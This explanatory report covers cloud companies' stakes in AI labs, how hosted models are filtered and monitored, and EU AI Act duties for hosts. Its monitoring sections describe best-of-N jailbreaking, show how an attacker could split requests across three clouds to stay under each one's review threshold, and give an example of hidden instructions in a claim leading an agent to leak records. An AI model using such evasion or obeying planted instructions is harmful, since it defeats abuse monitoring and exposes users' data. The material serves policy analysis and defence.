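Amazon and Google also own a combined 28 percent of Anthropic, according to the company's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At Anthropic's IPO price on November 19, 2026, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all into stock, but it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12 percent, a limit it chose not to waive. Its stake is already 14.6 percent, so the limit presumably counts shares differently.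 Fortune reported in June that Google's contract capped its stake at 15 percent.

| Investment | Size | Votes or board rights | Computing the lab agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27 percent in October 2025 | Gave up its observer seat in 2024 | $250 billion |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, $35 billion of it conditional | None announced | $100 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6 percent, for about $18 billion | No votes | At least $110 billion |
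| Google in Anthropic | 13.4 percent, for about $33 billion | No votes | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | $5 billion promised in late 2025, plus shares bought at the listing | No votes on the shares bought at the listing | At least $44.9 billion |

### Votes, seats and consent

The cloud companies that have invested in Anthropic can't outvote its other shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in order to sell shares, describes a class of nonvoting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners." The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote through a single share. That vote elects only three of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four.

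Anthropic says it created the trust to help balance profit against its public mission. The structure shuts out investors whether they want more safety or less. Amazon's shares would generally become voting stock if it sold them to an unrelated buyer, giving that buyer votes that Amazon never had.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Microsoft has had closer ties to OpenAI's board than Amazon or Google have had to Anthropic's. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023, and Microsoft later had a non-voting observer at OpenAI's board meetings.

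Contracts can also give an investor influence without voting rights. The FTC found that at least one of the partnerships let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. It also found that companies differed in how much they had used these rights. Much of the detail is confidential, and the published report often doesn't identify which partnership has which terms.

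Another contract barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own before the model was available on its partner's cloud. This right seems designed to protect sales. In an internal list of what it wanted from its partner, one cloud company described its "core ask" as getting new models at the same time as the partner. In theory, a cloud company with that right could also hold up a release that worried it.

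Microsoft also had a veto over OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. If the restructuring was not completed by the end of the year, OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion of investment, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft gained longer rights to OpenAI's technology and permission to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. Neither company announced any new safety commitment that Microsoft had demanded in return for its approval, apart from a brief reference to "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of models built after AGI.

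### Money and computers

An investor can attach conditions to money it has promised but not yet paid. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the published contracts let Google make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. That condition rewards Anthropic for selling more. Google could have tied the money to completed safety tests instead, but no one has reported such a condition. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, including the revenue targets, so there could be conditions that outsiders can't see.

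Going public made Anthropic less dependent on such promises. Google's purchase of about $10 billion of stock at the listing counted toward the money it had already promised, so Anthropic received that cash without having to meet the conditions. Zinner puts Anthropic's total proceeds at about $117 billion, compared with $70.7 billion in commitments that fall due in the year after September 2026.

A lab still needs its suppliers' computers, and Anthropic has warned that suppliers may favor "competitors in which they have invested." But a cloud company also needs large customers. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights don't prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

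### A safety board with two owners

As part of their partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed the most capable models before release. Microsoft said in October 2023 that it had used this process for several models, including GPT-4. This is the clearest public example of a backer taking a formal part in a lab's safety decisions.

But in the board's best-known failure, the investor skipped the review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, but later confirmed that some Bing tests had used an early version of the model before the board had reviewed the tests.

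OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. *The Optimist*, journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, describes a meeting in which Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one.

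A joint review can work only if both companies submit their models to it, and Microsoft was then rushing to challenge Google in search. The companies' announcements of new terms in October 2025 and April 2026 don't mention the board.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

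Within three days, Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of the staff. Altman was back by November 22, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Microsoft didn't need to cut off OpenAI's computing power, because it had a license to OpenAI's technology and enough machines to continue the work, and it was willing to hire the staff. Nadella said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything," in a remark the FTC later quoted. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they risked leaving the company with almost no employees.

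Whether Microsoft's power helped or harmed safety depends partly on why the board dismissed Altman. Toner later said that he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. In either case, Microsoft used its position to keep a valuable partner running and did not publicly make its support conditional on changes to OpenAI's safety practices.

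The episode is the best evidence that a lab's main backer can be very powerful without votes. It also shows that a backer with this power can defeat the people whose job is to restrain the lab. Anyone who hopes that a dominant investor would enforce safety has to explain why that investor would behave differently next time.

### The clause about artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's early agreements with its investor Microsoft licensed only technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. If OpenAI built a system far more powerful than its earlier ones, the nonprofit could therefore withhold it from Microsoft.

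The clause also gave both sides a financial reason to argue about the definition of AGI. OpenAI could escape some of its obligations by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft could keep its rights by disputing the claim. According to Fortune (2025), people saw the clause as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

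The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI gave an expert panel, instead of OpenAI's board, the final decision on whether AGI had been reached. It also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before then, the agreement limited the computing power it could use, but the limits were far above what any leading model had needed.

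The April 2026 amendment ended the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments. The Next Web describes this as the removal of the AGI clause, which it says had become "a governance liability rather than a practical safeguard." That seems a fair description of the clause by then. Removing it ended a financial reason to declare AGI, but it also removed a term that could have kept the most powerful models from an investor.

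### What could a backer demand?

Suppose a lab wants to release a new model immediately, but one of its backers wants a delay for more testing and threatens to withhold computing power for a year. How long a delay could the backer get?

Let s be the share of the lab's computing power that the backer supplies, t the number of months before other suppliers can step in, and r the fraction of the loss that they then replace. Over the year, the lab loses

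months of computing = s × (t + (1 − r)(12 − t))

If a backer stops supplying computing and other clouds can replace 80 percent of it after three months, a lab that got all its computing from the backer loses 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.8 months' worth over the first year. A lab that got only 40 percent from the backer loses 1.9 months' worth.

Suppose also that each month of delay hurts the lab as much as losing half a month of computing, because customers go elsewhere. The lab would then accept up to two months of delay for each month of computing it would otherwise lose.

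| Backer's share of the computing | What other suppliers replace | Computing lost | Longest delay the lab would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Nothing within the year | 12 months | 24 months |
| 100 percent | 80 percent after three months | 4.8 months | 9.6 months |
| 40 percent | 80 percent after three months | 1.9 months | 3.8 months |

A backer that supplies 40 percent of a lab's compute has some power over it, but much less than a sole supplier has. The backer's power shrinks further if the lab can drop its least valuable work first. If the lost compute supports only 20 percent of the value of the lab's work, the longest delay the lab would accept falls to 1.9 months.

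The first row may be closer to the truth for a lab that has always used one cloud. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure, and the FTC found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. Anthropic is better prepared to move because it already runs on several kinds of chips and rents from SpaceXAI as well as the big clouds. But SpaceXAI is also a rival, so turning to it would replace one rival with another.

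If all of a lab's backers made the same demand, the lab would have no other backer to turn to. Having several backers weakens an investor's influence mainly when the backers disagree about what the lab should do, or when one of them is willing to take the others' business.

### Would the backer carry out the threat?

A cloud company that has signed a contract to supply computers risks a lawsuit if it stops. More realistically, it could refuse to supply the lab's next expansion. That would matter to a lab that needs several times more computing power every year, but the lab would have time to look for another supplier.

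The backer could probably find another use for the machines. One cloud company told FTC investigators, in its internal documents, that it could resell or use the equipment built for its AI partner if the partner ran out of money. The backer would have more trouble protecting the value of its shares in the lab. If a dispute cut the lab's value by $100 billion, an investor with a 15 percent stake would lose $15 billion.

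Now suppose half of the lost value went to a competing lab, and the investor owned 15 percent of that lab too. The investor would get back $7.5 billion, halving the cost of carrying out the threat. Backing several labs can therefore make an investor's threats more believable, although each lab may also have more backers to turn to.

Microsoft is making the models in its products replaceable to cut costs and keep services running, but this would also make it easier for Microsoft to refuse to sell a model it considered unsafe. Refusing would be much harder for an investor whose products depended on that model.

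### Pressure to release early

The example so far assumes that the backer wants more caution than the lab does, but a backer may often want less. In that case, the same table would show how much a backer could gain by demanding an early release, and having several backers would protect the lab from that pressure.

There is some evidence that investors push labs toward speed and sales. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing before the joint safety board had reviewed it, and Google can make its funding depend on a lab's revenue. There is no comparable public case of an investor delaying a lab's release for safety reasons. If investors mostly push for speed and sales, weakening each one's influence is more likely to help safety than to harm it.

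A lab that can resist each backer separately may still be under pressure from all of them together. Anthropic's $70.7 billion in commitments for the year after September 2026 is about four times its third-quarter revenue. It owes much of this to cloud companies, which don't need to press it about release dates because bills that large already give it good reason to launch its next model quickly. The cash from its stock market listing gives it some room to delay a launch, but only for a limited time.

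A lab with many backers may be freer to be careful, but its managers must also want to be. Independence from Microsoft would not have slowed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 if OpenAI's managers were as eager to release it as Microsoft was.

### Would an owner of rivals want a slower race?

An investor with equal stakes in two labs gains nothing when one takes customers from the other, whereas an investor in only the winning lab does gain. The investor in both also has more to lose if an accident at either lab damages the whole industry. In the earlier model of a three-lab race, each lab counted only a third of the danger that its speed created. An investor with an equal share in each lab would count the full loss to the labs, though still not the harm to everyone else.

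No cloud company has a portfolio that balanced. If $100 billion of value moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would lose $14.6 billion on Anthropic. It would gain about $5.9 billion on OpenAI if it had made its full investment at the 2026 valuation, or about $1.8 billion if it had paid just the first $15 billion. Amazon would still prefer Anthropic to win. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is also far larger than its stake in Anthropic, and Google's Gemini competes with both labs.

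Economists have studied this effect mainly in other industries. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that US airfares were higher on routes where the same large funds owned shares in competing airlines, which suggests that the airlines competed less. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone later reexamined the evidence and concluded that common ownership had not raised fares. Even if the first study is right, it's uncertain how far it applies to AI, because investment funds can usually vote their airline shares, whereas Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic.

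Unlike a fund that only owns shares in airlines, cloud companies also earn money from the race between the labs. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy at least $210 billion of computing from Amazon. If both labs slowed down, Amazon's investments in them might be safer, but they would probably order less computing after their current contracts ended. An investor that owns parts of several labs may care less about which one wins but still want all of them to keep growing.

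Regulators also worry about these overlapping roles. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it opened its inquiry, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had concerned officials, Lichtenberg reports. Her concern was competition, and a remedy aimed at competition could have mixed effects on safety. If investors had to sell their stakes in rival labs, each investor would have a stronger reason to want the one lab it still backed to win.

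## Who looks after the safety of a hosted model in practice?

Cloud companies don't appear to have used their shares in AI labs to make the labs more careful. But they have a more routine role in safety because they run, or at least sell, other developers' models. Someone has to test each model, block dangerous requests and notice customers who are using it for fraud or hacking. Which company does this varies between clouds, and sometimes between models in the same catalog.

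Keeping a hosted model safe involves six tasks. Before the model goes on sale, someone tests what it can do and how easily users can talk it into causing harm, and someone trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Once customers are using it, filters check the text going in and coming out, and someone watches for customers who misuse it over days or weeks. When something goes wrong, someone has to respond and, in the worst case, withdraw the model.

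Training a closed model to refuse harmful requests is the developer's job, since the host normally has no right to change the weights. The host gets involved when customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), because this can weaken its refusals. When a customer fine-tunes a model that Microsoft sells directly, Microsoft checks the new version for harmful answers and classes it as deployable or not.

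Cloud companies also leave a good deal to the customer. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company tells customers that they are responsible for whatever they and their users put into a model and for what comes out. Microsoft tells customers to choose a suitable model, read its documentation and add safeguards of their own. (Whether such terms would protect a cloud company in court is a question of law.)

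### What Microsoft's two tiers promise

Microsoft makes its strongest promises about the models it sells directly. It reviews them under its own Responsible AI standards, provides support and guarantees a level of service. Partners and community contributors supply the rest of the catalog and typically check their own models. Microsoft says the models it has not evaluated include Anthropic's.

| | Sold directly by Microsoft | From partners and the community |
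|---|---|---|
| Examples | GPT, Grok, DeepSeek | Claude, open models from Hugging Face |
| Safety review before listing | Developer and Microsoft | Usually the developer alone |
| Support | Microsoft | Usually the developer, though Microsoft handles Claude |
| Switching off the default filter | Only with Microsoft's approval | Any customer can, where there is a default filter |
| Watching for abuse | Microsoft | Depends on who runs the model |

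Microsoft's guides are inconsistent about which models the default filter covers. One includes every model except audio models, while another includes only models that Microsoft sells. According to the catalog guide, customers can switch the filter off for partner models that Microsoft runs, and the filter doesn't work with APIs other than Microsoft's standard one unless the customer adds it separately. An engineer could therefore lose the filter accidentally by choosing another API.

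A customer has to apply to turn off the filter on a model that Microsoft sells directly, and Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program. Some customers have good reasons to turn a filter off. AWS gives the examples of police analysts who read threats and health workers who process notes about people in crisis. A filter can't detect from the words alone that these users mean no harm.

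The filter screens for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. It can also detect copyrighted text. Microsoft lists no separate category for help with computer attacks or biological weapons, the dangers that most worry people who study frontier models. For protection against those, customers depend mainly on safeguards the developer has built into the model or added around it.

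A filter set on an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model. In an example from Microsoft's guide, a customer checks a model's input and output for violence, then builds an agent with its own settings and no checks on its use of tools. The agent's filter still examines what the user types and what the agent finally answers, but not the instructions the agent sends to other software, through which it can do the most damage. Microsoft offers checks on tool use, but only as a preview.

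### Grok 4, the model Microsoft called "less aligned"

Microsoft's review is supposed to make the models it sells directly a safer choice, and in 2025 Grok 4 put that to the test.

Earlier that year, Microsoft had added DeepSeek's R1 in the month it came out. Nadella had sped up the testing and launch, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. A few months later, he pushed to have Grok 3 ready for Microsoft's developer conference in May, where Musk appeared with him in the opening presentation.

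In July the Grok chatbot posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X, Musk's social network. Days later, Musk introduced Grok 4, which Microsoft was preparing to sell. The posts reportedly caused considerable concern inside Microsoft, which spent the rest of July red teaming the new model, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. One source called some of the first reports "very ugly."

Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models the day they are released. For Grok 4, it instead planned a private preview for a small number of customers, and it had still made no public announcement in early August, a month after xAI released the model. By then Grok was in the news again for making unauthorized images of Taylor Swift.

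Microsoft eventually released Grok 4 to customers generally. On its catalog page for the model, *Grok 4* (2025), last updated that September, Microsoft disclosed that it had found Grok 4 "less aligned than other models evaluated and offered through Azure Direct." The model was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on tests of safety and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft advised customers to use its filter and add safety instructions. It also warned that Grok 4 might cause harms the filter doesn't cover, and told customers to run their own tests before relying on the model.

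Microsoft was much less blunt in the launch announcement. It wrote that the two companies had worked together for a month to "enhance responsible design" and had put Grok 4 through "a suite of safety tests." It called Grok 4 "not a deploy and forget model." It did not mention that Grok 4 had done worse than the other models, but referred readers to the catalog page for more about safety.

Microsoft's review delayed Grok 4, a well-known model, by at least a month, at some cost in sales, and gave customers a warning that xAI had little reason to write. But Microsoft still sold the model, and the catalog page doesn't list a score that would have kept it out, so it's hard to know how bad a result would have to be before Microsoft refused.

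Microsoft's different handling of R1 and Grok 4 suggests that it takes more care when a model has already caused public embarrassment. This is only one comparison, and the account of Microsoft's tests relies on unnamed sources. R1 may also have done well enough in testing to justify a quick launch.

Microsoft has therefore tested any model labelled "sold directly", but the model may have done poorly. Grok 4, for example, was in this evaluated tier with a poor result. Claude is in the unevaluated tier because Microsoft leaves its safety to Anthropic.

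Grok caused a bigger scandal in January 2026, when people on X used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Microsoft kept Grok models in its catalog, and Amazon and Google were listing Grok in November 2026. The Grok 4 model that Microsoft sells accepts images but produces only text, so Microsoft's customers could not have used it to make such images. Those customers had less protection against the weaknesses Microsoft had found in the model's text.

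### Who can see misuse?

When a customer uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft, Microsoft runs them and OpenAI never receives the prompts or answers. Microsoft's software checks for repeated signs of abuse and selects a sample of the suspicious requests. Another AI model usually reviews the sample, and Microsoft employees can read it if necessary. If Microsoft finds serious abuse, it can slow down or suspend the customer's account. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of storage and human review, though its software can still check their requests as they come in.

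Customers find Claude in the same Microsoft catalog and pay for it on the same bill, but Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor, meaning that it handles customers' data on their behalf. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can run some Claude models on either Microsoft's machines or Anthropic's. Anthropic operates the service in both cases. Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, run only on its own infrastructure.

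The choice of machines affects where the data goes, but not who reviews it. On Microsoft's machines, requests that Anthropic's safety systems flag stay in Azure, where Anthropic reviews them. Microsoft manages logins, billing and access.

Customers have had trouble working this out. In April, Meyer (2026, *Clarification Need*) asked on Microsoft's support forum what data Anthropic kept when customers used Claude through Foundry. A Microsoft moderator replied that no single document fully explained it, and that customers shouldn't assume Anthropic kept nothing. Anthropic's published policies now cover much of this, at least for its strongest models.

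Oracle has a similar arrangement for Grok and Gemini, which xAI and Google run on their own platforms. xAI and Google are therefore best placed to filter requests and notice abuse, even though the customer's account is with Oracle.

The developer of an open-weight model usually has no connection to the service that hosts it, so when Amazon hosts OpenAI's gpt-oss, Amazon may be the only company other than the customer that can notice misuse. Amazon stores suspicious requests to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days so that software can examine them for abuse, but it does not do this for gpt-oss.

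| Model and cloud | Who runs it | Requests stored to check for abuse | Who reviews them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT on Microsoft | Microsoft | A sample of suspicious ones | Software and Microsoft staff |
| Claude Fable on Microsoft | Anthropic | All, for at least 30 days | Software and Anthropic staff |
| GPT on Amazon | Amazon | Suspicious ones, for up to 30 days | Software |
| Claude Fable on Amazon | Amazon | All, for up to 30 days | Software and Amazon staff |
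| gpt-oss on Amazon | Amazon | None | No one |

These are the default rules, and some customers have exemptions.

AWS's *Data retention* helps explain Amazon's treatment of gpt-oss. It says that AWS staff review content only for models whose developer requires it. Anthropic can insist on this review because Amazon can't sell Claude without its permission. Amazon doesn't need the developer's permission each time it hosts an open-weight model, so the developer has much less power to make demands. Amazon could choose to watch open-weight models just as closely, but customers who dislike surveillance could take the same weights to another host.

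Weaker monitoring may be reasonable for a small model that can't do much harm, but it is harder to justify for one as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Customers who rent virtual machines and run the weights themselves also have to set up any monitoring.

### Why Anthropic wanted customers' prompts

Filters usually judge one request at a time, but some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1 in 200 chance, an attacker who tries 500 has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter with no record of the earlier attempts would treat the 500th like any other request, while someone reviewing them all together would recognize the attack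 immediately.

Anthropic therefore requires 30 days of storage for what it calls covered models, whose abilities make misuse more dangerous. In November 2026 these were the Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the policy applies wherever the models are sold, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic's filters come with the models too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. When Fable 5 went on sale through Amazon on June 9, requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or health that looked harmful went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to AWS. The customer then paid the older model's lower price.

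The storage rule caused more trouble. At launch, customers of Amazon's Bedrock service could use Fable 5 only if they let Amazon send their prompts and the answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff read them. Many companies had chosen Bedrock because the developers of its models never saw their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes the security researcher Chris Farris, who argued that Amazon had given up its role as a neutral party between companies and AI developers. A German user called the change a deal breaker. Health companies had contracts with Amazon that covered patients' data, but not necessarily with Anthropic.

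Amazon has since changed the rule. It still stores every request to Fable, but inside its own systems, and Amazon's staff do the human review that Anthropic requires. Anthropic no longer sees the content. Some customers, however, can use Fable without storage until the end of 2026. After that, Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the stored data on cloud systems they control, where automated checks can still examine it.

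This compromise protects customers' privacy from Anthropic, but it divides the evidence of misuse among the companies. Suppose each company investigates an account after 100 suspicious requests. An attacker could send 240 without being investigated by sending 80 through each of three services. Anthropic can compare requests on its own service with those on Microsoft's, but it learns about those on Amazon's only if Amazon warns it. OpenAI sees even less, since neither Microsoft nor Amazon shows it what customers ask its models.

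Amazon's reviewers may also know less about Claude's weaknesses than the people who built it, but they can connect suspicious prompts with other information about an Amazon customer, such as a history of abuse complaints.

Google adds only a narrow safety check of its own to Claude. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter that blocks images of child sexual abuse in customers' requests. The filter doesn't check Claude's output, and it works separately from Anthropic's filters. In the Claude service that Google runs itself, requests that must be stored under Anthropic's policy stay on Google's systems. Amazon also looks for images of child abuse and may report them to the authorities.

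### When a model has to come down

If a customer seems to be breaking the rules, Amazon emails questions to the address on the account and may suspend the customer if nobody answers. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes Amazon responsible for problems with the service and customers responsible for problems with what they build on it. If instructions hidden in an insurance claim made the insurer's AI agent leak other people's records, the insurer would probably have to discover the leak and deal with it, though Amazon would step in if the fault was in Bedrock.

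Withdrawing a model is a bigger step, and Anthropic had to take it three days after launching Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that Friday (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). At Anthropic's request, Amazon also cut off all users. Older Claude models stayed available.

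The models were unavailable for about three weeks. The US government then lifted the export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1.

A host may have prompted these events. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for the model and that Andy Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. If so, a cloud company did some of the most consequential testing of the year on a model it didn't develop, and helped to withdraw a product it was selling. Amazon also owned a large stake in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason to keep quiet.

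The report rests on one newspaper's account, so it is weak evidence of how hosts usually behave. But it shows why a second set of testers could be useful. Amazon's researchers had different habits and interests from Anthropic's, and they apparently found something that Anthropic had missed or had judged less serious.

Anthropic could withdraw Fable quickly because every copy ran on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled, which would not be true of an open-weight model.

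### Who tests for the worst dangers?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on testing AI models for abilities such as helping to build biological weapons. The 2025 versions concentrate on the companies' own models. Amazon's framework covers frontier models "developed by Amazon." Microsoft's framework calls for tests during and after a model's initial training, which normally only its developer can carry out. Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds at which Google should add safeguards to the models it develops. Amazon could therefore comply fully with its framework and still sell another developer's model without testing it for these abilities.

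Microsoft's newer rules are also about its own models. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which would require those models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than break rules to finish it. THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The draft would not cover GPT, Claude or Grok, although Microsoft sells all three.

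Microsoft gives customers a tool for testing what they build. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sends the customer's application hostile prompts, and another copy rates the answers. Microsoft found that the ratings matched people's judgments well for sexual content and self-harm but less well for violence and hate. The tool works best in English, and Microsoft recommends that people also check the results. The tool can help an insurer check whether its claims assistant might insult someone, but it wasn't designed to test whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack. Few customers have the experts to test for that risk themselves.

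Most of that testing takes place at the developers, as does testing under recent agreements with outside testers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

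It makes sense for outsiders to work inside the labs, because the labs have the unreleased models and the training records and can still change a model before anyone sells it. A thorough evaluation there also benefits customers of every cloud, whereas four clouds repeating the same tests would waste much of their effort. A host may have only a short time with a finished model, and customers can buy the model elsewhere while the host runs extra tests.

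A lab can't test every way that cloud customers will set up its model. One customer may switch off a filter, another may fine-tune the model, and a third may build an agent whose actions nobody checks. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can see many of these choices in their customers' settings and are better placed than the labs to test what happens when customers combine them.

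## What does the law require of a cloud that hosts someone else's model?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google can see how customers set up other developers' models, but as of December 2026 few laws require them to act on what they see. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have put most of the duties on the model's developer. A cloud company takes on similar duties when it does more than host, for example when it sells its own product built on the model. Courts could also hold a host liable under older law, such as the rules on defective products, but they have barely begun to consider the question.

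### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that put AI on the European market, wherever they are based, so it can bind American clouds and Chinese developers. The amended text published in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps that scope.

A company's legal duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A distributor passes a system along the supply chain without being its provider or importer. Anthropic, for example, is the provider of Claude. An insurer that builds a claims assistant on Claude is the provider of the assistant, and also its deployer once employees use it.

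A cloud that hosts Claude doesn't fit any of these roles well. The Act treats a model as one part of an AI system, which also needs things like a user interface, and only systems have distributors and deployers. A cloud that offers Claude through an endpoint passes along a model, so strictly speaking it isn't a distributor. (Clouds also let customers try models on a web page with a chat window, which looks more like a system. No court has decided where the line is.)

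Being a distributor would change little for now. Distributors have to check paperwork and stop supplying systems they think break the rules, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest. From then on, any company that supplies services for a high-risk system, possibly including a cloud company, will also need a written agreement with the system's provider about the information and technical access the provider needs.

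### What developers owe

The heavier duties already in force apply to providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or generate images or video from text. Providers must document the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

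The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It must also secure the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. A lab that rents its computers can't secure that infrastructure alone, so it needs its cloud company to commit to security measures by contract. The cloud company owes those duties to the lab, and the regulator would pursue the lab if the cloud company failed to meet them.

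Developers of open-weight models can skip some of the paperwork if the license is truly open and the model poses no systemic risk. They can lose this exemption by making money from the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists paid hosted access as a sign that a developer is doing so, but not optional paid services that leave the model freely available. A company like Moonshot, which publishes weights and charges for access, could argue that it only sells an optional service. It would be odd for a developer to lose the exemption because Amazon charges to run the model and pays the developer nothing.

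Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to recall a model. A developer can't withdraw a host's copies of an open-weight model, and because the recall power is aimed at providers, it's unclear what the host would have to do about those copies.

### When a host becomes the provider

Hosting alone doesn't make a cloud the provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm Freshfields lists public repositories and cloud services among the ways to put a model on the market for the first time. So a model that Europeans can already download from Hugging Face is on the market before Amazon adds it to Bedrock.

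This reasoning is weaker if the developer has excluded Europe. Meta, for instance, withheld the license for its multimodal Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the EU. When a developer clearly rules out European use, a company that builds the model into a system and sells the system in Europe becomes the model's provider. This rule fits poorly with a cloud that offers the model by itself there, since the cloud hasn't built it into a system.

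The Act also only partly settles who counts as the provider of a rebranded model. A cloud that commissions a model and sells it under its own name is the provider. But the Act's explicit rule on putting a new name on someone else's finished product covers only high-risk systems, so if a cloud bought the rights to an existing model and renamed it, a court would have to decide whether the cloud "had it developed."

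The law is simpler for finished products. Microsoft is the provider of Copilot, whichever model it runs on. When Copilot runs on Microsoft's own MAI models, Microsoft is also responsible for those as a model provider, even if it never sells them separately. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the rule behind this a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction."

Swapping models can change which regulator supervises an AI system. Recital 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems that come from the same corporate group as their model, with some exceptions. Generally, the AI Office would supervise Copilot when it runs on MAI, and national authorities would supervise it when it runs on Claude. The law doesn't specify who supervises software that picks a different model for each request.

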